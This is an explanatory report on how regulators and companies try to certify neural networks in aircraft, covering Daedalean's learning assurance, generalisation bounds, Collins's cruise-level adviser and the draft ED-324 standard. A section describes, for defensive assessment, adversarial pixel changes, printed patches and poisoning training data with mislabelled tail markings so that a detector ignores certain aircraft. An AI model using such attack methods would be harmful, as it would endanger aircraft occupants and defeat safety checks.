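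Suppose the controller has to pitch the nose up with an acceleration of 6 degrees per second squared. Its model predicts that the aircraft would supply 2 by itself and that each degree of elevator adds 4, so it moves the elevator by one degree. If the centre of gravity is further back than the model assumes, the aircraft might supply 5 by itself, and the actual acceleration would be 9 instead of 6. Sensor feedback can correct some of the error, but there is little time for that just after takeoff. The company's president, David Alexander, did not tell Trimble how large the actual error was or where the wrong figures came from.

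Alexander contrasted the 9.3 million flight hours on the company's standard autopilot with about 43 flights on the new one. The standard autopilot's record was not good evidence that the new one was reliable, because the new one had to fly much harder manoeuvres. Engineers could have tested for this kind of fault directly by deliberately giving the autopilot wrong values for weight and balance and checking whether the aircraft stayed controllable.

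### Clearance to test and certification for service

Gray told The Air Current that every test of the agents counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16, although he called the agents "completely unproven". An unproven agent can fly in a low-risk test because permission for the flight depends on the conditions around the agent: the safety trips, the altitude, the limited set of manoeuvres, the briefed opponent and the pilots ready to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says this let its team change an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems.

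Certification for routine service has to cover flights that were not planned as tests. The applicant needs evidence about each new version of the agent and about the whole operational design domain, including bad weather, failed sensors and opponents who do something new. Twenty-one flights with changing software would provide little of this evidence, and the standards for it in civil aircraft are still being written.

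Much of the protection also disappears when the pilot leaves the cockpit. The Air Force has flown learned agents on the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie, and its *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a "multi-layer safety framework" for them. A remote operator may be able to supervise such an aircraft, but Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that anyone who tries to intervene in a fight will lose. If he is right, a safety trip on a combat drone must hand control to another program. The obvious candidate is a conventional autopilot. After the YFQ-42A crash, the autopilot's designers would need to show that it can recover the aircraft from any flight condition the agent leaves it in, with its actual load of fuel and weapons.

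## Daedalean's vision systems: assurance of the training process

An unproven agent could fly the X-62A because safety limits and pilots served as safeguards. A company that wants to sell a learned component for ordinary aircraft needs evidence about the component itself. Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016 by former Google and SpaceX engineers, has tried to produce this evidence by controlling how it gathers data and trains its networks. Regulators call this learning assurance, meaning planned activities that give confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the data and training.

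Daedalean's most mature products watch for other aircraft. External cameras send pictures to an onboard computer, where a neural network picks out aeroplanes, drones, gliders and birds, including those that don't broadcast their position. The system warns the pilot, who decides what to do. PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne, is for aeroplanes, and Ailumina Vista is for helicopters. Daedalean wants both approved at DAL C, the level for functions whose failure would be major. In mid-2025 it expected approval by the end of that year, but as of December 2026 there is no confirmation that either product has received it.

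### Joint studies with the regulators

Daedalean developed its method with the agencies that would have to accept it. From July 2019 to March 2020, it worked with EASA on how safety-critical systems might use neural networks, with a camera system for landing guidance as the example. EASA published their report, known as CoDANN. A second project, which ran until May 2021, used traffic detection as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers what the first project left out, mainly the move from the computers that train a network to the one that runs it in flight.

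The FAA sponsored a third study, from September 2020 to September 2021, of a camera system that guides small aeroplanes to a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. A neural network locates the runway in the camera image, a converter uses the runway's shape in the image to calculate the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the successive estimates. The study covered two uses, assisting a pilot and landing the aircraft with full autonomy.

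In March 2021, the team flew 18 approaches in Florida on two flights, with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. According to a press release in AVweb (2022), the system recognised runways that were not in its training data as well as those that were. But by the 3/n rule, even 18 approaches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in six.

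One of the flights also showed why an ODD has to describe conditions as the sensor detects them. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the scene looked to the people on board. If the ODD specified only "daylight", a pilot could judge the light good enough when it was too dim for the camera.

Daedalean helped design the process that regulators might use to judge its products, which is a reason for caution. However, neither EASA nor the FAA has committed itself. The second EASA report disclaims any expectation of certification, and the FAA study is not FAA policy. Cima and colleagues report that developers of other aviation applications have tried the process successfully.

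### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second dip, which makes a W. Engineers first work down to a trained network and up through its tests, then down again to convert it for the aircraft's computer and up through a second round of tests. These are the steps, with an example of an error each should catch:

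| Step | What engineers do | Error to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | State what the component must do, how accurately and in what conditions | An omitted condition, such as low sun |
| Data management | Collect, label and prepare images for training, validation and testing | Missing conditions and wrong labels |
| Learning process management | Choose the measures of success, candidate networks and computing set-up before training | An average score that hides missed gliders |
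| Training | Train the candidates and compare them on the validation images | A network that memorises its training images |
| Learning process verification | Test the chosen network on new images and study its failures | Good results that don't carry over to new data |
| Model implementation | Convert the network for the flight computer | A simplification that changes the network's answers |
| Verification on flight hardware | Measure accuracy, running time and memory use | Lost accuracy, or answers that arrive too late |
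| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly | Test images that got into the training set |
| Requirements verification | Test the component against its original requirements | A network that passes its own tests but doesn't do what the system needs |

The process partly restores the requirements traceability that is lost with neural networks. For a requirement such as "detect gliders against cloud", engineers can point to the images of gliders against cloud used to train the network, and to the separate images used to test it. Balduzzi and colleagues mapped the steps of the process to the objectives of DO-178C.

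If engineers randomly split the frames of an approach video between the training and test sets, almost identical neighbouring frames can end up in both. A network that has memorised one frame will then do well on its neighbour, so its test score will be weak evidence of how it performs on new runways. Engineers can avoid this by putting each flight, or each airport, entirely in one set. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that the company had divided the world into regions and was collecting data across Europe and the United States. Daedalean checks each network on a separate dataset and then locks it so that it does not change in flight.

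Converting a trained network to run on the flight computer can introduce errors, even if the network has passed all its tests. To save memory and time, engineers may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, this rounds each of them by up to about 0.004. For a unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of about 1, the total will typically be off by 0.07, and by nearly 4 if every weight is rounded by the maximum amount in the same direction. Most images won't be affected, but a faint aircraft that only just crossed the detection threshold may fall below it. Cima and colleagues therefore treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the flight computer. The simplest way to check is to run the full set of test images again on that computer.

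### How far a test result carries over

Generalisation is how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data from the same domain. A generalisation bound puts a limit on the possible gap. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality. If engineers test a fixed network on n independent images, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

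2e^(−2nε²).

For 99.9 per cent confidence, this must equal 0.001, which gives ε = √(ln 2000 / (2n)). With 100,000 images, ε is about 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. If the network misses an aircraft in 2 per cent of the test images, engineers can be 99.9 per cent confident that its true miss rate is between about 1.4 and 2.6 per cent.

That is a precise result by the standards of machine learning, but aviation's targets are far lower. To bring the margin down to one in a billion, engineers would need nearly 4 billion billion images. If the network makes no mistakes, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule applies and gives a tighter bound. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 100,000 correct answers rule out error rates above about 0.007 per cent. But a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the network could still get two or three wrong every hour.

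The bound also requires engineers to choose the network before they look at the test results. If they test 1,000 networks on the same images and keep the best, its score may be partly luck. They can allow for this by making the inequality hold for all 1,000 at once, which widens the margin only from 0.6 to about 0.85 percentage points. To do this, they must keep count of the networks they test. If they keep adjusting a network in response to its test results, the calculation no longer applies. Cima and colleagues warn that careless reuse of the test set can invalidate the guarantee.

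Other bounds use the training data, so they need no separate test set. But the simplest bound of this kind has to hold for every network that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 100,000 images, the margin is more than 1,000 percentage points, so the bound is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

Mathematicians have found much tighter bounds, and EASA funded MLEAP, a two-year project ending in 2024 that tried some of them. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out using three examples: a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, one that finds damage on aircraft, and networks for ACAS Xu. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive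 for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights gave better scores to networks that generalised worse.

For a large vision network, that leaves the test set as the main evidence. Galibert and colleagues also caution against relying on a single score, and ask what 95 per cent accuracy means and how the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. Misses scattered at random over a long encounter may do no harm, because the network will probably detect the aircraft in the next frame. If all the misses are of aircraft approaching from below the horizon, the network has a serious fault that the score does not show.

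### From single frames to a whole approach

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent images, but video frames from the same approach are far from independent, because the runway, weather and dirt on the lens stay much the same throughout. At ten frames a second, a three-minute approach produces 1,800 frames, so 100,000 frames may come from only about 56 approaches. In the worst case, where each approach counts as a single sample, the margin grows from 0.6 to 26 percentage points.

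The persistence of errors matters even more for the finished system, which relies on a filter to smooth them out. Suppose the network's estimate of the aircraft's sideways position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 metres, and the filter averages 100 frames. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 1 metre and will practically never be 10 metres off. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average has a typical error of about 4 metres. Assuming a normal distribution, it will be more than 10 metres off about one time in 60. A constant error, such as one caused by a slightly crooked camera, doesn't average out at all.

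Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured how long errors persisted from frame to frame. They compared the system's output without a filter, with a moving average, and with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction based on the earlier ones. For the tracking stage, they estimated the probability of failing to detect a runway and the average time between interruptions in tracking.

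The safety assessment also used fault trees, which work back from a dangerous outcome to the combinations of faults that could cause it. One tree covered guidance that disappears without warning, and another covered guidance that is wrong without warning. The second failure is more dangerous because a pilot who knows the guidance has failed can stop using it.

Suppose the filtered position is badly wrong on one approach in 1,000, and an out-of-distribution detector, like those tried on TaxiNet, misses one bad image sequence in 100. If these failures were independent, wrong guidance would go undetected on one approach in 100,000. If the detector instead misses half of the sequences that cause these position errors, the rate rises to one approach in 2,000. The fault tree should therefore use the detector's miss rate on the network's actual failures, but engineers may have few such failures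 to measure it with.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the project's scope limited their analysis, but they believe the analysis contains all the elements of a complete safety assessment. They show how to connect a network's errors to the failures of an aircraft system.

### How complete are the data?

All these calculations also depend on the test images resembling what the aircraft will meet in service. Engineers check whether the data are complete, meaning that they include every relevant condition, and representative, meaning that each condition appears as often as it does in operation.

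The number of images needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly as conditions are added. If engineers divide distance, height and sideways position into ten ranges each, and add six times of day and five kinds of weather, they get 30,000 combinations. If 100,000 images are spread among these at random, about 1,100 combinations will have no image. Adding four types of runway surface raises the total to 120,000 combinations, and the same images would leave 43 per cent of them empty. Real flights leave more gaps than random sampling, because pilots rarely fly far from the normal approach path. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how much of the required range of positions their data covered, and they added synthetic runway images to the real ones.

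Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a glider, a representative set of 100,000 images contains about 100 gliders, and a network that misses every glider can still score 99.9 per cent. Engineers may add thousands of glider images so that the network learns to recognise them, but the set no longer reflects normal traffic. They can keep a representative set for estimating the overall error rate and report results for gliders separately. A hundred glider images give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality, so engineers may need many more for the separate result.

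Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 sources on how to assess them. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis. Methods for images and tables of numbers were somewhat useful, but those for speech gave no helpful results. Completeness is hard to measure objectively because engineers would need to know everything that could happen in operation.

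They recommend using the operational design domain (ODD) to determine what data to collect, then using the trained network's mistakes to find what data is missing. This is sensible, but the second step can reveal a gap only if an available image exposes it.

### Disturbed images and deliberate attacks

The MLEAP team also studied how disturbed inputs, such as noisy images, affect networks. They concluded that in most cases engineers can verify robustness only around particular inputs, unless the network has few inputs. Trials of the working system are the most practical option, but Galibert and colleagues suggest them mainly for low-criticality functions. They recommend combining formal, statistical and practical methods.

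Attackers make the problem harder because they choose the disturbance. A simple detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. If noise makes each pixel one shade lighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can lighten or darken each pixel by one shade so that every change pushes the score the same way, moving it by 100. A person would see almost no difference between the two pictures. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in an image in much the same way. Tests with random noise can therefore make a network look far safer than it would be under attack.

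An attacker would need access to the camera or computer to change individual pixels in flight, and with that access could probably do damage in simpler ways. A printed patch on the ground or on another aircraft requires no such access. It covers only a small part of the picture, but the attacker can make it as bright or strange as necessary. The patch has to work as its distance, angle and lighting change, which makes the attack harder than altering a single stored image.

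Balduzzi and colleagues placed patches on some runway images and blurred square areas of others to measure the network's sensitivity to each part of the image. They also mapped which areas influenced its output. Such tests can show that a network is relying on a nearby road instead of the runway markings. They are weaker evidence of how the network would respond to an attack, because an attacker would search for the most harmful pattern and position.

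Poisoned training data would be harder to find. If someone added 500 pictures of aircraft with a particular tail marking to a set of 100,000 images and labelled them all as empty sky, the network might learn to ignore aircraft with that marking. If no test image contained the marking, the network's accuracy would look normal, and the generalisation bound would not reveal the problem because it covers only images like those in the test set. The independent data check in the W-shaped process could find the false labels, but only if the checkers looked at enough images themselves or traced where each one came from. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain, on average, about five of the mislabelled pictures.

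Specialists from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman raised this threat in the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). They objected that standards bodies were writing protections against accidental errors but not against attacks. Existing aviation security standards could help protect the software on the aircraft, but offered no protection against poisoned data. The specialists also described how attackers could extract a model from a product to work out how to influence its later training, or create conditions in which the system never uses the model.

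The association wanted SAE and EUROCAE to cover these threats in the first issue of their standard. Otherwise, it warned, applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and regulators could not approve them. The standard is still in draft. EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, a month after the association's paper. According to Galibert and colleagues, EASA's guidelines include deliberately misleading inputs among the changes a model should withstand. This covers altered images and patches, but a poisoned network could still pass tests for these because it would fail only on inputs with the attacker's marking.

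### The delayed approval of PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type, and asked EASA to validate it at the same time. In April 2022, EASA issued a certification review item and the FAA an issue paper. Regulators use these documents to set out how they will deal with a novel design.

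Daedalean planned at that time to have both traffic detection and landing guidance certified at DAL C in 2023, then to raise the landing system to DAL B in 2024 so that the system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency. These dates slipped, and Warwick's later forecast for PilotEye, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, was "by year-end or early in 2025". By May 2025, Daedalean had also applied to EASA for approval of Ailumina Vista on small helicopters, and was working to install the system for the Brazilian operator Helisul (AIN, 2025). Certification was expected by the end of 2025, according to *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a promotional article AIN published the next month.

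The regulators had completed two of four audits by then. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, which appeared after news of Daedalean's sale in August 2025, still reported two completed audits, with the third due to begin that summer. In the usual FAA sequence, the first two audits cover planning and development, the third covers verification and the fourth is a final review. If Daedalean's audits followed this sequence, the regulators had examined how the company planned to build and check the network but had not finished examining the test evidence, where the problems of rare failures, related frames and incomplete data would arise.

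DAL C makes the task easier than it would be for a system that flies the aircraft. For large aeroplanes, the conventional limit for a major failure is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and regulators may accept higher rates for small ones. SourceHere, which carries Daedalean's marketing material, lists more than 1,200 hours of flight testing for Ailumina Vista. Even if no failures occurred in those hours, that would only rule out rates above about one in 400 hours, which is 250 times the limit for large aeroplanes. The rest of the evidence has to come from image tests, analysis and the development process.

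A missed glider is less serious if the pilot is still looking out of the window, but a pilot who trusts the system may look out less. Boeing's assessment of MCAS went wrong partly because it assumed too much about how pilots would respond, so Daedalean would need evidence of how pilots behave after months with its system. Pilots most need help when visibility is poor, but AOPA reports that the cameras perform worse as visibility falls. It also reports that Daedalean is working on infrared cameras.

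Destinus, a Dutch maker of uncrewed aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 for about $225 million. *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (ASDNews, 2026) reports that civil development will continue and that Daedalean's technology will also go into interceptors, cruise missiles and drone swarms. Gouverneur moved from running Daedalean to overseeing Destinus's military programmes. Neither ASDNews's nor Aerospace Testing International's report of the sale mentions a certificate for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista.

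Gouverneur told Scerri that uncrewed and military aircraft, which don't need civil certification, were "excellent proving grounds" for the technology. They could supply many flight hours and unusual images. But a civil applicant could count those hours only to the extent that the network, cameras and conditions matched those of the civil version, and would have to repeat the verification steps for a new network trained on the military images.

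## Collins's cruise-level adviser: an FAA-agreed route for a small neural network

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for an aircraft to cruise at, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. Unlike Daedalean, which built networks for a task that conventional software does poorly, Collins chose a task that conventional software already does well. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, as saying that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path.

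The best altitude changes during a flight. A jet flying at its most efficient speed and angle of attack needs air pressure in proportion to its weight, and at airliner heights the pressure falls by 1 per cent about every 200 feet. An aircraft that has burned off a tenth of its weight in fuel should therefore fly roughly 2,000 feet higher. However, flying lower can use less fuel if there is a strong headwind higher up.

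The function is DAL D, the level for functions whose failure would be minor. A bad recommendation would usually waste fuel. The pilot can check it against the aircraft's performance data, and needs clearance from air traffic control before changing altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Cofer of Collins, explain that the low level let the company and the FAA concentrate on new kinds of evidence without exposing anyone to much risk. The trial also didn't have to settle what should replace structural coverage for a neural network, because DO-178C requires that coverage only at levels A to C.

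### What Collins and the FAA agreed

Collins started the FAA's issue-paper process for novel designs with a white paper on three subjects:

- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain (ODD)
- the training data, how engineers collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings used in training
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

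Ford said the company worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. The approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, records an agreed means of compliance for the neural-network version of the function. It applies to several technical standard orders (TSOs), which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network got no relief from the requirements for being only part of a larger program.

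The issue paper establishes only what Collins has to show. The company would still have to produce that evidence for the finished equipment and obtain a TSO authorisation to manufacture it. Installing the equipment in an aircraft needs a further approval. There is no public confirmation that the FAA has authorised any product containing the network.

The project has shown that a manufacturer and a regulator can agree in advance on the evidence for one small neural network. This is useful progress, but it is a much earlier stage than a certified product. Ford told the conference that "we proved it could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project demonstrated that such algorithms can be certified under existing processes. Both claims go further than the public record.

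### Learning from one project at a time

The agreement fits the strategy in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. The agency doubted that a single guideline could define the evidence for every use of AI, so it chose to tailor issue papers to individual projects. After several projects of the same kind, it would write a position paper setting stable policy for that use, and later an advisory circular with general guidance. The agency scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 but gave no date for the circulars. In *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for AI, sums up the approach as "from specific projects to generalized understanding".

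Companies can't tell in advance what the FAA will accept. The roadmap acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier to bringing products to market.

It proposes studying three uses of AI: solving equations that take too long to solve in flight, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings. The cruise-level adviser is an example of the first. Goodloe explains in NASA slides on machine learning that this kind is easier to assure because a conventional method already works and the network is just more efficient or better, so engineers can derive a specification from what they already know. If nobody knows how to build the function conventionally, the only specification may be a large set of data.

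The FAA also wants to gain experience where failures do little harm, but this does not limit early projects to advisers. According to the roadmap, level D may be appropriate even for a small-drone system that could cause loss of control, because society accepts more risk from small drones than from airliners. A learned component could therefore control a small drone at the same assurance level as the adviser that recommends an airliner's altitude.

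### The six characteristics

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to set requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. Because the FAA focuses on the finished model, it is concerned that the draft industry standard concentrates too much on the development process.

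The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues. The examples are invented, and assume that the slower algorithm supplies the correct altitude.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Example for the cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | On those data, the network's altitude is within 200 feet of the algorithm's on average |
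| Behaviour | Output for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The ODD covers weights of 50 to 80 tonnes, so any advice at 85 tonnes is unintended |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, the average difference is 250 feet |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | With no error above 2,000 feet in 10,000 new cases, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur in fewer than 3 in 10,000 |
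| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1 per cent change in weight moves the recommended altitude by about 200 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid range of inputs | The data include every combination of weight, wind and temperature bands |

The slower algorithm makes most of these far easier to measure than they would be for a vision system. If engineers find a gap in the data, they can use the algorithm to calculate the missing cases instead of flying an aircraft to collect images. At one second per case, a single processor could produce 3 million new test cases in about 35 days. If the network made no large errors on them, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one in a million on the rate of such errors.

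Aircraft cruise at fixed levels, so engineers should measure sensitivity using the altitude before the software rounds it to a permitted level. If the available levels are 35,000 and 37,000 feet, a tiny change in the aircraft's weight can switch the rounded recommendation from one to the other even when the network is working correctly.

The FAA defines unintended behaviour by the operational design domain (ODD), so terrible advice at 70 tonnes, a weight inside the ODD, would count only as an error, and a low average error could hide it. A limit on the largest error would catch it. None of the six would reveal a mistake in the algorithm the network copies, such as wrong fuel-consumption figures, because the network would reproduce the mistake and still score well.

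### Arguing that a network's errors are harmless

The Overarching Properties offer another way to build the case. For the cruise-level adviser, intent would mean describing what pilots want, for example the cheapest altitude that the aircraft can safely hold rather than just the cheapest. Correctness would mean that the installed network recommends that altitude. Innocuity would mean that nothing else about the network has an unacceptable effect.

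In its roadmap, the FAA calls assuring innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It planned research into the kinds of aberrant behaviour that learned systems show, so that designers could allow for them.

The agency has also sponsored work on how to argue for the three properties when the component is a neural network. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) was an early report on the approach. A team led by GE Aerospace tried these arguments on a DAL D example, then on a harder one in a report the FAA published in July 2026. In this hypothetical DAL A system, three cameras feed three perception units, each with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading on the runway after touchdown. The flight management system combines the estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

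Since engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, the GE team's argument for innocuity works from failures instead of parts:

1. Engineers identify every way in which the network and its input filter could contribute to an unacceptable effect. This includes a wrong answer to an ordinary image that happened not to be in the training data.
2. They write a requirement to mitigate each one, either in the component itself or in the equipment that uses its output.
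3. If the list is complete and every item on it has a mitigation, no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect.

The weak point is that the list is hard to prove complete mathematically for systems in real-world environments, as the team acknowledges. The second step is still useful because it lets other equipment handle errors that no requirement on the network could prevent.

Such mitigations are difficult to get right. For example, one of the team's requirements is that the flight management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch three networks making different mistakes but could miss similar ones. The chosen network's squared-error score was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. If darkness pushed all three estimates the same way, they would agree on a wrong position.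 One version of the system also has no human to take over, so an announcement would have to trigger an automatic response. The requirement is a research example, and a real DAL A system would need many more.

### EASA's runway-overrun candidate

In Europe, one of the first approvals may go to a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the crew when a landing aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Pilots have less time to check its output than they do with a cruise-level adviser. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected it to be among the first AI applications that EASA approved, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the agency's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There is no public confirmation that EASA has approved a neural-network overrun system.

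An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 70² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres to stop, or 2,450 metres if a wet surface halves the braking. Engineers can compare a network's predictions with such calculations and with recorded landings, so the function could be nearly as easy to specify as the cruise-level adviser. But at touchdown speed the aircraft travels 210 metres if the pilot spends three seconds deciding whether to believe the alert, and if the network fails to issue an alert, the pilot has nothing to check.

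### From advice to control

Evidence about a network does not automatically apply to a new use. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, argues that a machine-learning component's safety depends on the system it is used in. The cruise-level adviser has the three features that Neogi recommends looking for in the first functions chosen for flight systems: clear requirements, a way to check the answer and a way to correct a wrong one.

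Suppose the adviser makes six recommendations an hour and one in 10,000 is wrong by more than 2,000 feet. It would then make one large error about every 1,700 hours, which is tolerable while a pilot reviews each recommendation. If the autopilot climbed to each recommended altitude by itself, and a wrong climb counted as a major failure, the conventional limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would require an error rate 60 times lower. Engineers could still test for that rate, but they would need 1.8 million cases without a large error, which would take three weeks to calculate at one second each. The cases would also have to resemble real flights, and the algorithm would have to be correct.

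They could also keep the slower algorithm on board to check each altitude the network recommended before the autopilot acted on it. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why designers would use a trusted system only as a backup if it can guarantee safe performance. Here the reason would be speed, because the network could search all the altitudes quickly and the algorithm would need to check only one.

The runway-alignment system is harder to check. A simulator can supply the true position for every image it generates, but the value of the test results depends on how realistic those images are. There is also far less time to correct a mistake. An aircraft rolling at 65 metres per second and pointing three degrees off the centreline moves sideways at 3.4 metres per second, so it would go from the middle to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway in under seven seconds.

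The procedures from the Collins project should be easier to reuse than its safety case. At any assurance level, engineers need to keep records of their data and training and check that the flight computer reproduces the trained network's outputs. But when the GE team moved from its DAL D example to the runway system, it had to revise its safety arguments to cover image processing before the network, errors that remain after training, and flight without a human supervisor.

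Neogi also warns of "criticality creep", in which a system is gradually used for more important work than its original assurance covered. An airline might ask for the adviser to be connected to the autopilot, or crews might get into the habit of accepting every recommendation without checking. Even with the network's weights unchanged, its safety assessment would then be out of date, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS was after the company extended the system to low speeds.

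## ED-324/ARP6983 and the EASA proposal: rules still being written

An issue paper such as Collins's specifies what one company has to show for one function, whereas a published standard would give every applicant the same list of evidence. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that produced the 2021 Statement of Concerns is writing such a standard for machine learning, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. EASA is also drafting European rules on AI in aviation, and its proposal refers to the committee's draft. Both texts are unfinished, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for learned components at the two highest assurance levels.

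### The machine-learning constituent

The standard deals with a unit called the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to the FAA, defines this as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure the constituent as a whole because parts that are correct separately can fail together. For example, a network might be trained on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, while the aircraft's camera software supplies values between 0 and 255. The network's answers will then be useless, even if the camera software meets its specification and the network exactly matches the trained one.

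A constituent can contain several hardware and software items, such as a program that prepares camera images and a graphics processor that runs the network. It can also be part of a single item, such as a cruise-level network inside a flight management program.

Some constituents contain several models with different limits. A landing system might use one network for daylight images and another for infrared images at night. The constituent's operational design domain (ODD) would include both day and night, but each network's ODD would include only one. Werner finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on defining these domains and tracing them to one another.

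### From requirements to flight software

The draft standard's lifecycle follows the W-shaped process that Daedalean used. The lifecycle starts after system engineers have assessed the hazards in the usual way and set the constituent's requirements. Developers then design the constituent's architecture, prepare the data, and build and train the model.

They also have to validate and verify the result. Validation checks whether the requirements and architecture suit the purpose, while verification checks whether the datasets, data processing and trained model meet the requirements. A traffic detector that finds every aircraft within one kilometre, as required, would pass verification, but validation should reveal that the required range is too short, because two aircraft closing at 200 metres per second would cover it in five seconds.

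The existing standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, then apply unchanged. Before that, developers must ensure that the model will perform as well on the aircraft's architecture. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers cannot check the model's performance one item at a time.

Suppose a designer splits a network between two processors. Rounding in the first changes the values it sends to the second by up to 0.01, which its tests allow. The second passes its tests with no error, but it multiplies one of those values by 30 to calculate a position in metres. The position can then be wrong by up to 0.3 metres even though both items passed their tests, so engineers have to compare the assembled constituent with the trained model.

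According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is either correct or incorrect, like any other software. But a learned component is correct if it meets a performance threshold. If the requirement allows a detector to miss 2 per cent of aircraft, a detector that misses 2 per cent is correct, and the safety assessment of the whole system has to account for the misses.

### What the first issue leaves out

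The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover equipment on the ground and in aircraft, with or without a crew. But it will apply only to frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only to items at IDAL C or D. If the hazard assessment leads to a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard.

Daedalean's traffic detection (DAL C) and Collins's cruise-level adviser (DAL D) fit within these limits. The X-62A's agents do not, because they learned by reinforcement. GE Aerospace's hypothetical DAL A runway system does not fit either. The restriction to supervised learning could also exclude some safety monitors. For example, an autoencoder that flags unfamiliar images learns from unlabelled images, which engineers usually class as unsupervised learning.

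The committee presents the limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limits also restrict the standard to levels where less testing is needed to show that failures are rare enough. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate above 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure takes a hundred times as many failure-free hours as ruling out a rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major one.

Security is outside the scope of the first issue, although the Aerospace Industries Association had asked for it to be included. In July 2025, the committee approved a security subgroup, which will produce a separate report. Another subgroup is writing a report on human factors, which the first issue also omits.

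### The delay to the end of 2026

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then held a public consultation from 1 August to mid-September, announced in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At that time, the committee planned to hold a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publish in June.

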